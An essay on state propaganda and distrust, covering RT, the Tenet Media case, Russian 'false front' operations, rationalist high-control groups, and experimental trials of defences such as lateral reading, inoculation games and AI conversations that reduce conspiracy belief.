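If propagandists have to build on what an audience already thinks, their work is easier when that audience distrusts its own newspapers and government, because they can feed the distrust without arguing for any story of their own. The Russian state broadcaster Russia Today, launched in 2005, adopted the slogan "Question More" around the time it shortened its name to RT in 2009. In one British advertisement, RT merged the faces of Barack Obama and the Iranian president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad and asked who posed the greater nuclear threat. In another, it asked whether climate change was more science fiction than science fact.

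Questions like these are hard to fact-check. The slogan is also decent advice, and a viewer who applied it evenly would question RT too. But RT's managers don't seem to have wanted that. Mona Elswah and Philip Howard interviewed current and former RT journalists for *Anything that Causes Chaos* (2020) and concluded that one of RT's aims was to discredit Western media by encouraging conspiracy theories about them. The paper's title comes from one interviewee's description of the channel's line. RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, told *Der Spiegel* in 2013 that there was no objectivity, "only approximations of the truth by as many different voices as possible". If she were right, a viewer would have little reason to prefer a newspaper that corrects its mistakes to a channel that doesn't.

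### The firehose of falsehood

Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews, of the American research organisation RAND, gave the wider method its best-known name in *The Russian "firehose of falsehood" propaganda model* (2016). On their account, Russian propagandists use many channels at once, publish fast and repeat themselves constantly, and don't mind whether their stories are true or consistent with one another.

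After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russian officials and media offered explanations that could not all be true. They suggested that a Ukrainian fighter had shot the airliner down, that a Ukrainian missile battery had done so, and that the intended target was Vladimir Putin's plane. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian over the attack and found that the missile had come from territory held by Russian-backed separatists.

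Contradicting itself like this could help a government that only wanted people to stop believing the investigators, much as spreading doubt helped the tobacco companies, though it would be a foolish way to make people believe one particular story. Several stories may also work better than one on people who have already rejected the official account. Van Prooijen and colleagues found that such people mostly pick one alternative over the others, so a propagandist who offers five has a better chance of offering one that suits them.

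Paul and Matthews don't think the method needs a distrustful audience, though. They explain its success through ordinary psychology: people give more weight to a message that seems to come from several sources, and repetition makes it seem truer. Their RAND report draws on earlier psychological research and didn't test Russian broadcasts on anyone, so it explains why the firehose might work but doesn't show that it does. They also trace part of the approach to the Cold War, when Soviet propagandists tried to get people to act in Soviet interests without realising it. Two recent operations depended on people who didn't realise whose interests they were serving.

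### Tenet Media

On 4 September 2024 American prosecutors unsealed charges against two RT employees, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*, RT wired about $9.7 million to a Tennessee video company between October 2023 and August 2024, nearly 90% of all the money the company received. The money came through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, and the payments were often labeled as purchases of electronics, including one of $318,800 for iPhones.

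Prosecutors did not name the company, but reporters soon identified it as Tenet Media, which the Canadian commentator Lauren Chen had founded with her husband, Liam Donovan. It called itself a "network of heterodox commentators" and featured six right-wing American and Canadian internet personalities. CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* reports that one of them was to receive $400,000 a month for hosting four weekly videos, plus a $100,000 signing bonus, and that a second was to receive $100,000 per video.

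The money supposedly came from a rich European financier called Eduard Grigoriann, whom the Russians had invented. According to the indictment, one commentator asked for more information about him and received a one-page profile. It mentioned "social justice", a phrase Americans associate with the left, and the commentator apparently worried that Grigoriann might be a progressive. The two founders knew where the money came from and, as The Record notes, had referred to their funders as "the Russians".

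Kalashnikov worked at Tenet as an outside editor, and Afanasyeva used the names Helena Shudra and Victoria Pesti. In February 2024 she wanted the company to post a video of a well-known American commentator admiring a Russian supermarket. A producer complained to one of the founders that it felt like "overt shilling", but posted it when told to. The producer had noticed the slant but had no way to trace the company's funding.

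After gunmen attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, Afanasyeva asked a founder to blame Ukraine and the United States. She wrote that the mainstream media had spread "fake news" that ISIS had claimed responsibility, but ISIS had claimed it on its own news channel. Anyone could have learned this from an ordinary newspaper, but her message gave the reader a reason not to check one. The founder replied that one of the commentators was happy to cover the story.

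Three of the commentators, Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson, said after the indictment that they had not known about the Russian money and were victims of the scheme. Prosecutors also described the commentators as deceived, and Michigan Public's *How Russian operatives covertly hired U.S. influencers to create viral videos* (2024) calls them unwitting. Pool added that nobody else had controlled the content of his show. If all this is true, the commentators were paid without knowing by whom, and they may also have been sincere believers in what they said. If the allegations are right, the founders knew whom they were working for, so they don't fit any of the three roles. Viewers who passed the videos on were unwitting carriers.

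Either greed or distrust of the mainstream media could explain why the commentators failed to ask where the money came from. A person who trusted every newspaper in America might also have avoided awkward questions about $100,000 a video, so their failure to ask doesn't show that distrust was to blame.

It is also unclear whether RT got much for its money. The company posted nearly 2,000 videos, which received more than 16 million views on YouTube, or about 8,000 each. If all the money went toward the YouTube videos, RT paid roughly 60 cents a view. Prosecutors said most of the videos promoted RT's aim of widening American political divisions, but the videos covered subjects such as immigration and inflation that these commentators discussed anyway.

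Tenet closed within days, and YouTube removed its channel. The indictment did not charge the founders or any of the commentators, and the two Russians were still at large when the charges became public. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. She also told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the foreign-agent registration law, one of the laws used in the Tenet case, to conduct resembling traditional espionage. A similar scheme would therefore be less likely to lead to charges now.

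### A research centre with real researchers

Tenet's staff knew they were producing political opinion, but the people who worked for the Social Research Center in Latin America thought they were doing research. The centre presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* reported that the company had banned a group of Russian accounts whose users appeared to run the centre.

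Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, describes how the operators hired researchers under the name Mia Clark, paid their salaries and directed their work. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, OpenAI's investigators concluded that the local employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" and did their research in good faith. None of the reports suggests that these researchers, who answered what looked like a job offer, were unusually distrustful or credulous.

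Elsewhere the same operators relied on people's trust in officials. They told their superiors that in May 2026 they had written to schools in Lima from a fake address belonging to the regional education authority, instructing the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some schools reportedly complied and sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

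The head teachers spread the hoax unwittingly, and the reporters probably did too. The politician seems more like a sincere believer, since many Poles had reasons to hate Bandera long before the emails reached Lima. A school that distrusted every official message would have avoided the hoax but also ignored genuine messages from the ministry. Phoning the authority to check would have been better.

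The operation's effect is harder to judge. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their bosses, and they sometimes took credit for things they had not done. OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's investigators did find news stories matching the Peruvian claims. They rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads because a political figure had responded publicly. This was the highest rating they had given to an operation they disrupted, but it does not show that the stories changed anyone's mind.

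OpenAI's investigators have exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and those that placed material in real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. An example from August 2026 is the International Burke Institute, a Russian-run "expert community" that claimed to be in Israel. The institute, which attracted little attention, listed scholars as affiliates without asking them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *the influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, a former American intelligence official writes that at least three of these scholars were current or former experts at the council, and that none of them had heard of the institute.

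Hiring real journalists doesn't guarantee a propaganda site an audience. In 2020, people linked to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that had run fake American accounts during the 2016 election, set up a news site called Peace Data. They hired freelance journalists who did not know who owned it. The site wrote mostly for left-wing readers who distrusted their governments, but few people had read it by the time Facebook and the FBI exposed it.

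Foreign influence operations also use complaints that people already have. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described accounts, probably Chinese, that posted comments blaming new data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans already sincerely held this view, and OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread far. Someone who dismissed the complaint because Chinese accounts had repeated it would be making the mistake of reversed stupidity.

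### What the campaigns changed

The best evidence on the 2016 campaign comes from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Gregory Eady and colleagues, 2023), which combined several surveys of the same Americans that year with records of what appeared in their Twitter feeds. The study found no meaningful relationship between seeing posts from the Russian accounts and later changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

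One reason may be that the posts were a small part of what people saw. In the last month of the campaign, respondents had on average about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Exposure was also very uneven, with 1% of users accounting for 70% of it. People who called themselves strong Republicans saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats and independents.

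An earlier study led by Christopher Bail (2020) found a similar result among 1,239 American Twitter users in late 2017. Those who interacted with the Russian accounts showed no detectable change on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour over about a month. The people most likely to interact with these accounts were heavy Twitter users who were very interested in politics and whose networks already shared their views. Neither study can rule out small effects or effects on other platforms. Neither covers the emails that Russian hackers stole from the Democrats in 2016, which reached the public mostly through established newspapers and broadcasters.

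RT's content has had clearer effects in experiments. In *Questioning More* (2021), Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter showed Americans material from RT, and support for the United States giving up its role as a cooperative global leader rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. It rose among both Republicans and Democrats, even when the researchers told participants that the Russian government paid for RT. But the material did not improve people's opinion of the Russian government or change their views on domestic politics.

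An experiment has everyone read the material and asks for their opinion minutes later, so its effects are likely to be larger than those of a channel few Americans watched. Strikingly, though, knowing the source didn't help. Perhaps readers judged the arguments on their merits, which is reasonable if the arguments are good. Or perhaps learning who funds a channel doesn't tell people what it has left out.

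Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, compared Ukrainian villages near the border that happened to receive Russian television in 2014 with nearby villages that did not. Reception increased the vote for pro-Russian parties on average. It persuaded people who already leaned towards Russia, but had little effect on firmly pro-Western voters or pushed them further away. This closely resembles the effect of Nazi radio on antisemitism, and it fits Mercier's view that propaganda works mainly on people who already half agree.

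More recent work suggests that AI tools make such campaigns cheaper to run rather than more persuasive. *Generative propaganda* (Morgan Wack and colleagues, 2025) examines a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet and began using AI to write its articles in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive and credible as the old ones. Co-author Darren Linvill told NPR that AI had helped an Iranian operation more than the Russian one in Latin America, because the Iranian operation's English prose was good enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists.

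Distrustful people may respond more to this material, or they may just see more of it. Charlotte Wagnsson (2023) surveyed Swedish adults and found that about 7% used RT or its sister outlet Sputnik. These users trusted politicians, institutions and established media less than other Swedes did, and they agreed more with the views the two outlets promote. The paper, *The paperboys of Russian messaging*, also describes people who share such articles even when they don't particularly trust them. The survey took place at one point in time, so the users may have come to RT because they already agreed with it.

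Wagnsson and two colleagues interviewed members of the same audience and found a more mixed picture. Some of the Swedes used RT because they disliked the establishment and thought their own media hid things. Others, much like Arendt's cynics, thought all media lied, so RT was no worse than the rest. But some were curious about what the other side was telling its public, and some read it with obvious reluctance. A team led by Rhys Crilley (2022) found that most of RT's Twitter followers hardly ever engaged with its posts and tended to see them alongside mainstream news.

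So distrustful people seem to be more exposed to propaganda, at least in Sweden, as would be expected if people who give up mainstream outlets look for others. There is much less evidence that the same amount of propaganda affects them more. The Americans in the Carters' experiment changed their views across party lines, the Ukrainians changed theirs according to what they already wanted, and Eady and colleagues compared people by party rather than by trust. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure people's distrust first, then give everyone the same RT articles and equally slanted articles from an official source they dislike.

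### Rationalists and their cults

Influence operations are mostly brief and conducted from a distance, but a high-control group, in which a leader or the other members govern much of a person's daily life, can influence someone for years. The most useful cases come from the rationalist community, which grew up around the website LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on how to think more accurately. Its members study reasoning errors for pleasure. Many hold views that most people find odd, above all that artificial intelligence may soon kill everyone, and they are proud of following an argument to its conclusion.

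Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, asks in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (*Asterisk*, 2025) how its members could have ended up in at least half a dozen strange small groups, two of which came to believe they were dealing with demons. Brennan concentrates on the three most harmful: Leverage Research, the Zizians and a camp called Black Lotus.

Leverage Research was a Californian organisation that aimed to improve the world through a new theory of the mind, which its founder, the philosopher Geoff Anders, had developed outside academic psychology. Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account of it in 2021. Many members lived together, and they worked on one another's minds in long sessions called debugging, where a member's debugger could also be their supervisor. Curzi wrote that towards the end, rival factions came to think they were planting harmful mental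 objects in each other, and her group spent hours at a time trying to remove a "demon". She suffered for a long time after she left.

Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader built a metaphysical system out of a role-playing game. Several women accused him of abuse in 2018. The Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops for the community, later admitted that it had mishandled earlier complaints about him. In this case, a small but established organization vouched for the wrong person.

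The Zizians take their name from Ziz, the pen name of the blogger Jack LaSota. LaSota had moved to California to help prevent an AI catastrophe but fell out with the community's organisations and came to see them as corrupt. Most of the followers were young, highly educated and vegan for strict moral reasons. LaSota taught that the two halves of a person's brain could have different moral characters, and encouraged attempts to let one half sleep while the other stayed awake, which in practice meant going without sleep. Some of the group lived on boats and later in trucks on a landlord's property. Police connect six violent deaths with the group, including those of the landlord and a Border Patrol agent, both in January 2025, and prosecutors have charged several people associated with it.

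Brennan thinks Yudkowsky implicitly promised in his essays that readers could learn an art of thinking that would fix their lives and help save the world. No existing art of thinking was that effective, and some readers who had been counting on one were ready to follow anyone who claimed to have found it. People who believe everyone may die soon will also put up with a great deal from a leader who seems able to prevent it.

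Rejecting accepted beliefs is only part of the danger, which Phil Goetz had described years earlier on LessWrong in *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009). He argued that people who grow up with a religion learn from those around them which of its commands to ignore, while a convert may read the book and try to obey all of it. Similarly, clever people who have taught themselves to take every argument seriously can lose the ordinary habit of not acting on absurd conclusions, a habit Scott Alexander defended as epistemic learned helplessness. Anna Salamon, a founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, wrote in 2020 that some of the centre's work had disoriented people by weakening the common sense they had relied on.

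Others in the community have objected that such explanations identify the wrong cause. After Curzi's account appeared, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, compared it with her own time there and described a psychotic episode she had in 2017. She connected the episode partly with secrecy and constant talk of the end of the world. Alexander replied that much of the trouble came from a separate circle around one charismatic man, who he thought taught people to see normal society as thoroughly corrupt and to free themselves from its conditioning. He later added that the man disputed this. If Alexander was right, a teacher who told people whom to distrust was more dangerous than the community's general willingness to question convention, as Nguyen's theory of echo chambers would predict.

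Leverage ran its own inquiry and reported that members' experiences ranged from very good to very bad. Since members with similar opinions about academic psychology had such different experiences, those opinions alone can't explain how they fared.

### Unconventional beliefs or isolation?

Rejecting conventional views is far from enough to put a person under a leader's control. Thousands of people have read the same essays and accepted the same unpopular arguments about AI without joining a high-control group. In early 2020, the community's readiness to disagree with officials also helped many of them prepare for a pandemic while some governments were still playing it down.

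A person doesn't have to reject accepted beliefs to be drawn into a high-control group. Jim Jones built the Peoples Temple within a mainstream Protestant denomination, and he attracted members with social work and racially mixed services. Many of those who followed him to Guyana, where more than 900 died in 1978, were ordinary churchgoers who had accepted a minister with good credentials. Jones then moved them to a jungle settlement where he controlled the food, the post and the passports.

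Brennan's three groups had roughly similar conditions. At Leverage, a person's employer, housemates, friends and amateur therapist could all be the same few people, so leaving could mean losing a job, a home and friends at once, and outsiders were poorly placed to notice that something was wrong. The Zizians had little money and few remaining friends outside the group. Sleep loss alone can make people suspicious and confused. These conditions would harm even a person with entirely conventional opinions. In an ordinary job, an employee who thinks the boss is wrong about psychology can still go home in the evening.

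Research on recruitment has also found that beliefs matter less than one might expect. For *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), John Lofland and Rodney Stark followed early American converts to the Unification Church, whose members outsiders call Moonies. They found that people converted after forming close ties with members while their ties to outsiders were weak or absent. Dissatisfaction with conventional religious answers did matter, since most converts had been looking for others beforehand, but many dissatisfied people never converted. Eileen Barker later studied the same church in Britain for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Of more than a thousand people who attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979, about nine in ten did not join, and most of those who joined left within a few years.

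If recruitment works this way among rationalists, the people at risk are those who arrive in a new city with no job and no other friends, and unconventional views matter partly because they lead people to make such moves. A young person who becomes convinced that AI will end the world may quarrel with their family about it, move to California and need a place to live. The belief has then led to isolation, but it would not have if the family had been more patient or the rent lower.

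Unconventional views can also remove a reason for leaving a high-control group. Someone whose housemates start searching each other's minds for demons would normally notice how crazy this would sound to an old friend. A person who has learned to treat "that sounds crazy" as a sign of lazy thinking loses that warning and may also dismiss the friend's alarm. Ayn Rand's circle in New York preached independent judgement above almost everything, yet when she expelled her closest associate, Nathaniel Branden, in 1968, many followers denounced him without knowing what he had done. Yudkowsky used her circle as a warning to his readers in 2007.

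Nobody has compared members of such groups with similar rationalists who stayed out, so the relative importance of these causes is a matter of judgement. Leverage would be the best group to study first, because it had dozens of members who shared a theory but differed in where they lived, whom they answered to and how many friends they kept outside the group. Those outside friends might matter most. In 2023, more than a year before the killings of January 2025, somebody put up a website warning rationalists about the Zizians by name, but such a warning mainly helps people who do not already regard its author as corrupt.

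## Trials of methods for resisting manipulation

People who believe a warning may apply it to everything they read, including what is true. Trials of warnings and other safeguards therefore have to measure belief in true claims as well as false ones.

### Warnings and media-literacy tips

In 2022 a team led by Emma Hoes tested several common safeguards on 2,008 Americans, 2,147 Poles and 1,972 people in Hong Kong. Some participants saw mock Facebook posts with tips for spotting misinformation, similar to those Facebook has published, and some saw tips for spotting partisan bias. Other groups saw fact-checks or news reports about the spread of misinformation, and a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two invented ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

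Among the Americans, the tips on misinformation lowered the average rating of the invented statements by 0.14 points. The tips on bias didn't significantly lower those ratings, but they lowered the ratings of the true statements by 0.10. An ordinary news report about misinformation lowered both ratings almost equally, by 0.14 for the invented statements and 0.13 for the true ones. Most people see far more true news than false, so a reader who reacted like this would probably be wrong more often.

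Fact-checks did best, lowering the ratings of the invented statements by about 0.35, and in the United States they were the only safeguard that improved discernment. In Poland, no safeguard improved discernment, and the ordinary news report made it worse. In Hong Kong, where the sample was younger, Hoes and her colleagues found no significant effects. When they questioned the American participants again a week later, both the good and the bad effects had disappeared.

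Five statements are a small basis for judging anyone, and more than a third of the participants failed a check on what the posts had said. An earlier trial of Facebook's own tips, by Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020), went better. The tips lowered belief in mainstream headlines but lowered belief in false ones more, widening the gap in belief between the two by 26.5% in an American sample and by 17.5% among highly educated Indians. They had no effect in a sample from a largely rural part of northern India. Tips like these seem to be a weak safeguard that sometimes helps, and they slightly reduce trust in good reporting.

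### Searching online

People who distrust the news often say they do their own research. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*. They asked people to judge recent news stories and encouraged some to search online first. Professional fact-checkers had separately decided which stories were false. In an experiment with 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. If 30 in 100 people would have believed a false story without searching, about 36 would believe it afterwards. Four repetitions of the experiment gave consistent results.

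Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality outlets, but Aslett and colleagues found no consistent increase for true stories from mainstream ones. Searching therefore mainly made people more likely to believe stories from less reliable outlets. The study did not select participants for distrust, so this half of the uneven pattern can appear in people who don't reject accepted beliefs.

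The effect was strongest among people whose searches returned poor results, and their search terms seem to have mattered. One false story in the study said that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Few careful outlets use that phrase, so searching for it mostly returns pages by people who already believe in the famine, while searching for "famine" and "United States" returns ordinary reporting.

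Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd call gaps in search results "data voids". Before November 2017, hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas. When a gunman killed 26 people in a church there that month, people searched for the name before reporters had published much, and others quickly filled the gap with claims that the killer was a left-wing activist. A manipulator can also invent a term, fill the search results for it and then tell followers to look it up rather than take his word for it, so that they think they have checked his claim. Nieman Lab suggests that the feeling of having worked something out for oneself is very powerful, which might make such beliefs harder to give up.

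### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means leaving a web page soon after arriving to find out what others say about the people behind it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew noticed the habit when they watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge websites. One task was to compare the sites of two American doctors' groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body, with tens of thousands of members. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples.

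All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did. The historians and students tended to stay on each site and read it closely, looking at its design, its references and the tone of its articles. The people who run a site can make all of these look respectable. The fact-checkers opened new tabs and within a few minutes knew why the smaller group existed.

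Several classroom trials suggest that students can learn lateral reading. In 2022 Wineburg and colleagues published a trial from the government classes of an American school district, in which 271 students had six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading and 228 had their ordinary classes. The students who had the lessons improved more at judging online sources. Jessica Brodsky and colleagues (2021) tested a similar course with college students, hardly any of whom read laterally beforehand. Afterwards they read laterally more often and judged the sources more accurately than students in other sections.

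These trials provide less evidence about thresholds, because many of the tasks used sites that concealed something, such as a climate change site funded by fossil-fuel companies. A student who distrusted every site would have judged those sites correctly. The markers also gave credit for students' reasons, which reduces the problem, but a test with equal numbers of good and bad sources would be better.

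Lateral readers search for information about the source, whereas Aslett's participants were misled when they searched for the claim itself. Propagandists find it much harder to fill the search results for a known lobby group's name than for a phrase nobody has used before. But a lateral reader still has to trust someone's account of the source. If an encyclopedia lists a site as belonging to a public relations firm, a blanket distruster can dismiss the entry as a lie.

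### Inoculation

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire studied how well people hold on to beliefs they have never heard challenged. He chose statements that almost all Americans accepted, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal if possible. In one experiment, students who had read no arguments either way rated their agreement with these statements at an average of about 12.6 on a 15-point scale, while those who had read a single essay against them averaged 6.6.

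McGuire then tried to protect the beliefs in advance. Reading arguments for a statement before the attack hardly helped, and the average still fell to 7.4. Students who first read a few arguments against the statement, with replies to them, averaged 10.3. He compared this to a vaccine, in which a weakened germ prepares the body for the real one. The protection also worked fairly well against arguments the students had not seen refuted, perhaps because they had learned that the belief was open to attack and had begun to think of answers.

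This result counts against unquestioning acceptance as much as against blanket distrust. Someone who has never heard an argument against brushing teeth or vaccines has no answer ready for the first plausible person who offers one. People who accept a belief because everyone does are therefore poorly protected if they move among people who reject it.

But inoculation can protect a false belief as easily as a true one. An echo chamber leader who tells followers in advance what outsiders will say uses much the same method as McGuire.

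Modern researchers have tried to inoculate people against techniques of manipulation instead of particular arguments. In the browser game *Bad News*, which Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden helped to create, the player runs a fake news site and gains followers by stirring up anger, impersonating real organisations and inventing conspiracies. Players usually rate the reliability of some posts before and after the game. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about COVID-19. The researchers also made cartoon videos, each about one technique, and ran them as YouTube advertisements in 2022. Viewers who answered a question within a day of seeing an advertisement were about 5% better at recognising the technique than people who had not seen it. However, recognising a technique when asked about it is easier than noticing it in a story one wants to believe.

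Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* explains that early reports on these games focused on how much misinformation players caught, which also rises if players just become more suspicious of every item. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of the two games. When the true and false items were comparable, players were no better at telling them apart, only more likely to call any item false.

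Comparing the average ratings of true and false items doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a very trusting reader accepts 91% of true headlines and 60% of false ones, then becomes stricter and accepts 80% and 40%. The gap grows from 31 points to 40, which looks like an improvement, but d′ is about 1.1 both times. Higham and his colleagues argue that many trials of safeguards have made this mistake. The same mistake could affect the 26.5% that Guess and colleagues reported and the discernment scores in Hoes's trial.

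Defenders of inoculation replied in 2025, when Almog Simchon and colleagues, including van der Linden, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants using signal detection theory. They plotted the share of false items that people caught against the share of true items that people wrongly called false. Someone who only becomes more suspicious moves along a curve on this graph, whereas getting better at telling true from false raises the whole curve. The games and videos both raised the curve, and people didn't become more inclined to call everything false. Simchon and colleagues concluded that inoculation can be used widely without making people generally distrustful.

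Stafford thinks the reanalysis is rigorous and that inoculation is more likely to work than he had thought. He is still concerned that all 33 experiments came from the defenders' own research group. If the false items shared some giveaway that real propaganda lacks, participants could learn to spot the giveaway, and more experiments of the same kind would not reveal the problem. The 33 studies are therefore not fully independent evidence.

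Another meta-analysis pooled individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found nearly the opposite. In those experiments, inoculation and media-literacy training made people more skeptical overall without improving their discernment. The choice of items may explain the conflict, since a lesson on emotional language should help when the false posts are emotional and the true ones are calm, but should do harm when a true report describes something terrible. Researchers on both sides could test this by running a joint trial with headlines they agreed on beforehand. Until then, the claim that these games improve discernment is plausible but unsettled.

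### Paying attention to accuracy

An accuracy prompt is a short reminder to think about whether something is true, meant to change what people share more than what they believe. In one experiment by Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues, published in 2021, people were willing to share 37% of the false headlines that suited their politics, but a separate group rated only 18% of them accurate. Many people seem able to recognise a false headline but don't think about its accuracy when deciding whether to share it.

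The researchers then sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to the right-wing sites Breitbart and Infowars, asking for their opinion on the accuracy of a single non-political headline. Over the following day, these users shared links to somewhat more reliable sites. When Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 of their experiments, with a total of 26,863 participants, such prompts lowered people's willingness to share false headlines by about 10% and hardly changed their willingness to share true ones. Other researchers who repeated one of the experiments found a much weaker effect.

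Prompts to think about accuracy can make people use the judgement they have, but they can't improve it. A person who thinks the evening news is fiction and a forged letter is genuine will still share the letter after thinking hard about accuracy, and might even be more likely to share it.

Ruth Mayo, who ran several of the experiments in which distrust improved reasoning, no longer recommends distrust as a defence against disinformation. *Trust or distrust?* (Mayo, 2024) argues that distrust can stop people from accepting claims automatically but can also drive them towards false ones. The Hebrew University's summary of the paper explains that distrustful people may embrace an alternative story because they have rejected the usual one. Mayo recommends an evaluative mindset, in which a person pauses to ask whether a claim is accurate before accepting or rejecting it. She also calls this the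 Cartesian mindset, presumably after Descartes's view that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to believe it.

Her paper reviews earlier experiments and doesn't test a course in this way of thinking. The work on repetition gives the approach some support, because judging each statement when it first appeared greatly reduced the illusory truth effect. The mindset seems well suited to a person deciding about one headline, but applying it to everything would be exhausting. Someone without the relevant knowledge also couldn't judge a claim about vaccine chemistry, however long they paused.

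### Conversations with an AI system

The safeguards described so far give everyone the same lesson, but conspiracy believers often have their own evidence, so a general rebuttal may not answer what convinced them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. The researchers then gave each person's answer to the language model GPT-4 Turbo and told it to persuade that person to give up the theory. The conversation had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about a neutral topic.

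Participants rated their belief in a summary of their own theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more among those who discussed their theory than in the control group, and in the second, 12.3 points more. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the middle of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Their belief had not risen again when Costello and colleagues contacted them ten days and two months later. The reductions were far larger than most attempts at correction had achieved, and they are evidence against the idea that believers hold on to these theories only to satisfy psychological needs.

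People who trusted institutions less changed their minds less, so the conversations worked least well on those closest to blanket distrust. The conversations still had some effect in every group the researchers examined, including people who endorsed almost every theory on a list of fifteen.

The exact figures from 2024 are not quite right. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in *Science* in 2026, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues posted corrected data that covered 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still showed a reduction in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his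 students had reproduced the result in two experiments. Their replications matter because Costello, Pennycook and Rand took part in most of the other trials.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) later repeated the procedure with 1,290 believers, changing one feature at a time to find out why the conversations work.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
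|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| The AI system informed people without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| Its replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants thought they were in a debate with it | 11.9 |
| Participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| It argued without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the facts made a clear difference, though the groups were too small to detect differences of less than about six points. In a second experiment with 903 believers, a single tailored message had roughly four-fifths of the effect of a conversation. Costello and colleagues conclude that people could have much the same effect if they knew enough. Belief fell slightly more among people who trusted AI, but it also fell by more than ten points among those with fairly low trust in it. The believers seem to have responded to evidence from a source they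 did not especially trust, which blanket distrust should have prevented.

Other trials tested the method on beliefs that might be harder to change. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested it on 1,224 people who believed such theories. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The conversations lowered their confidence in those claims more than a plain statement that the claims were wrong, and appealing to participants' values worked no better than giving them information. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, a trial with 955 participants, found that people did not need to know they were talking to a machine, which is consistent with *Just the Facts*.

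Conversations with a language model should be least effective at reducing conspiracy beliefs when an event has just happened and little is known about it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested such conversations within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about seven points more than in a control group, around half the effect on older theories. The conversations also worked better than a list of the known facts. When almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, the model relied less on evidence and more often told people that it was too early to judge and that an unanswered question is not a sign of a plot.

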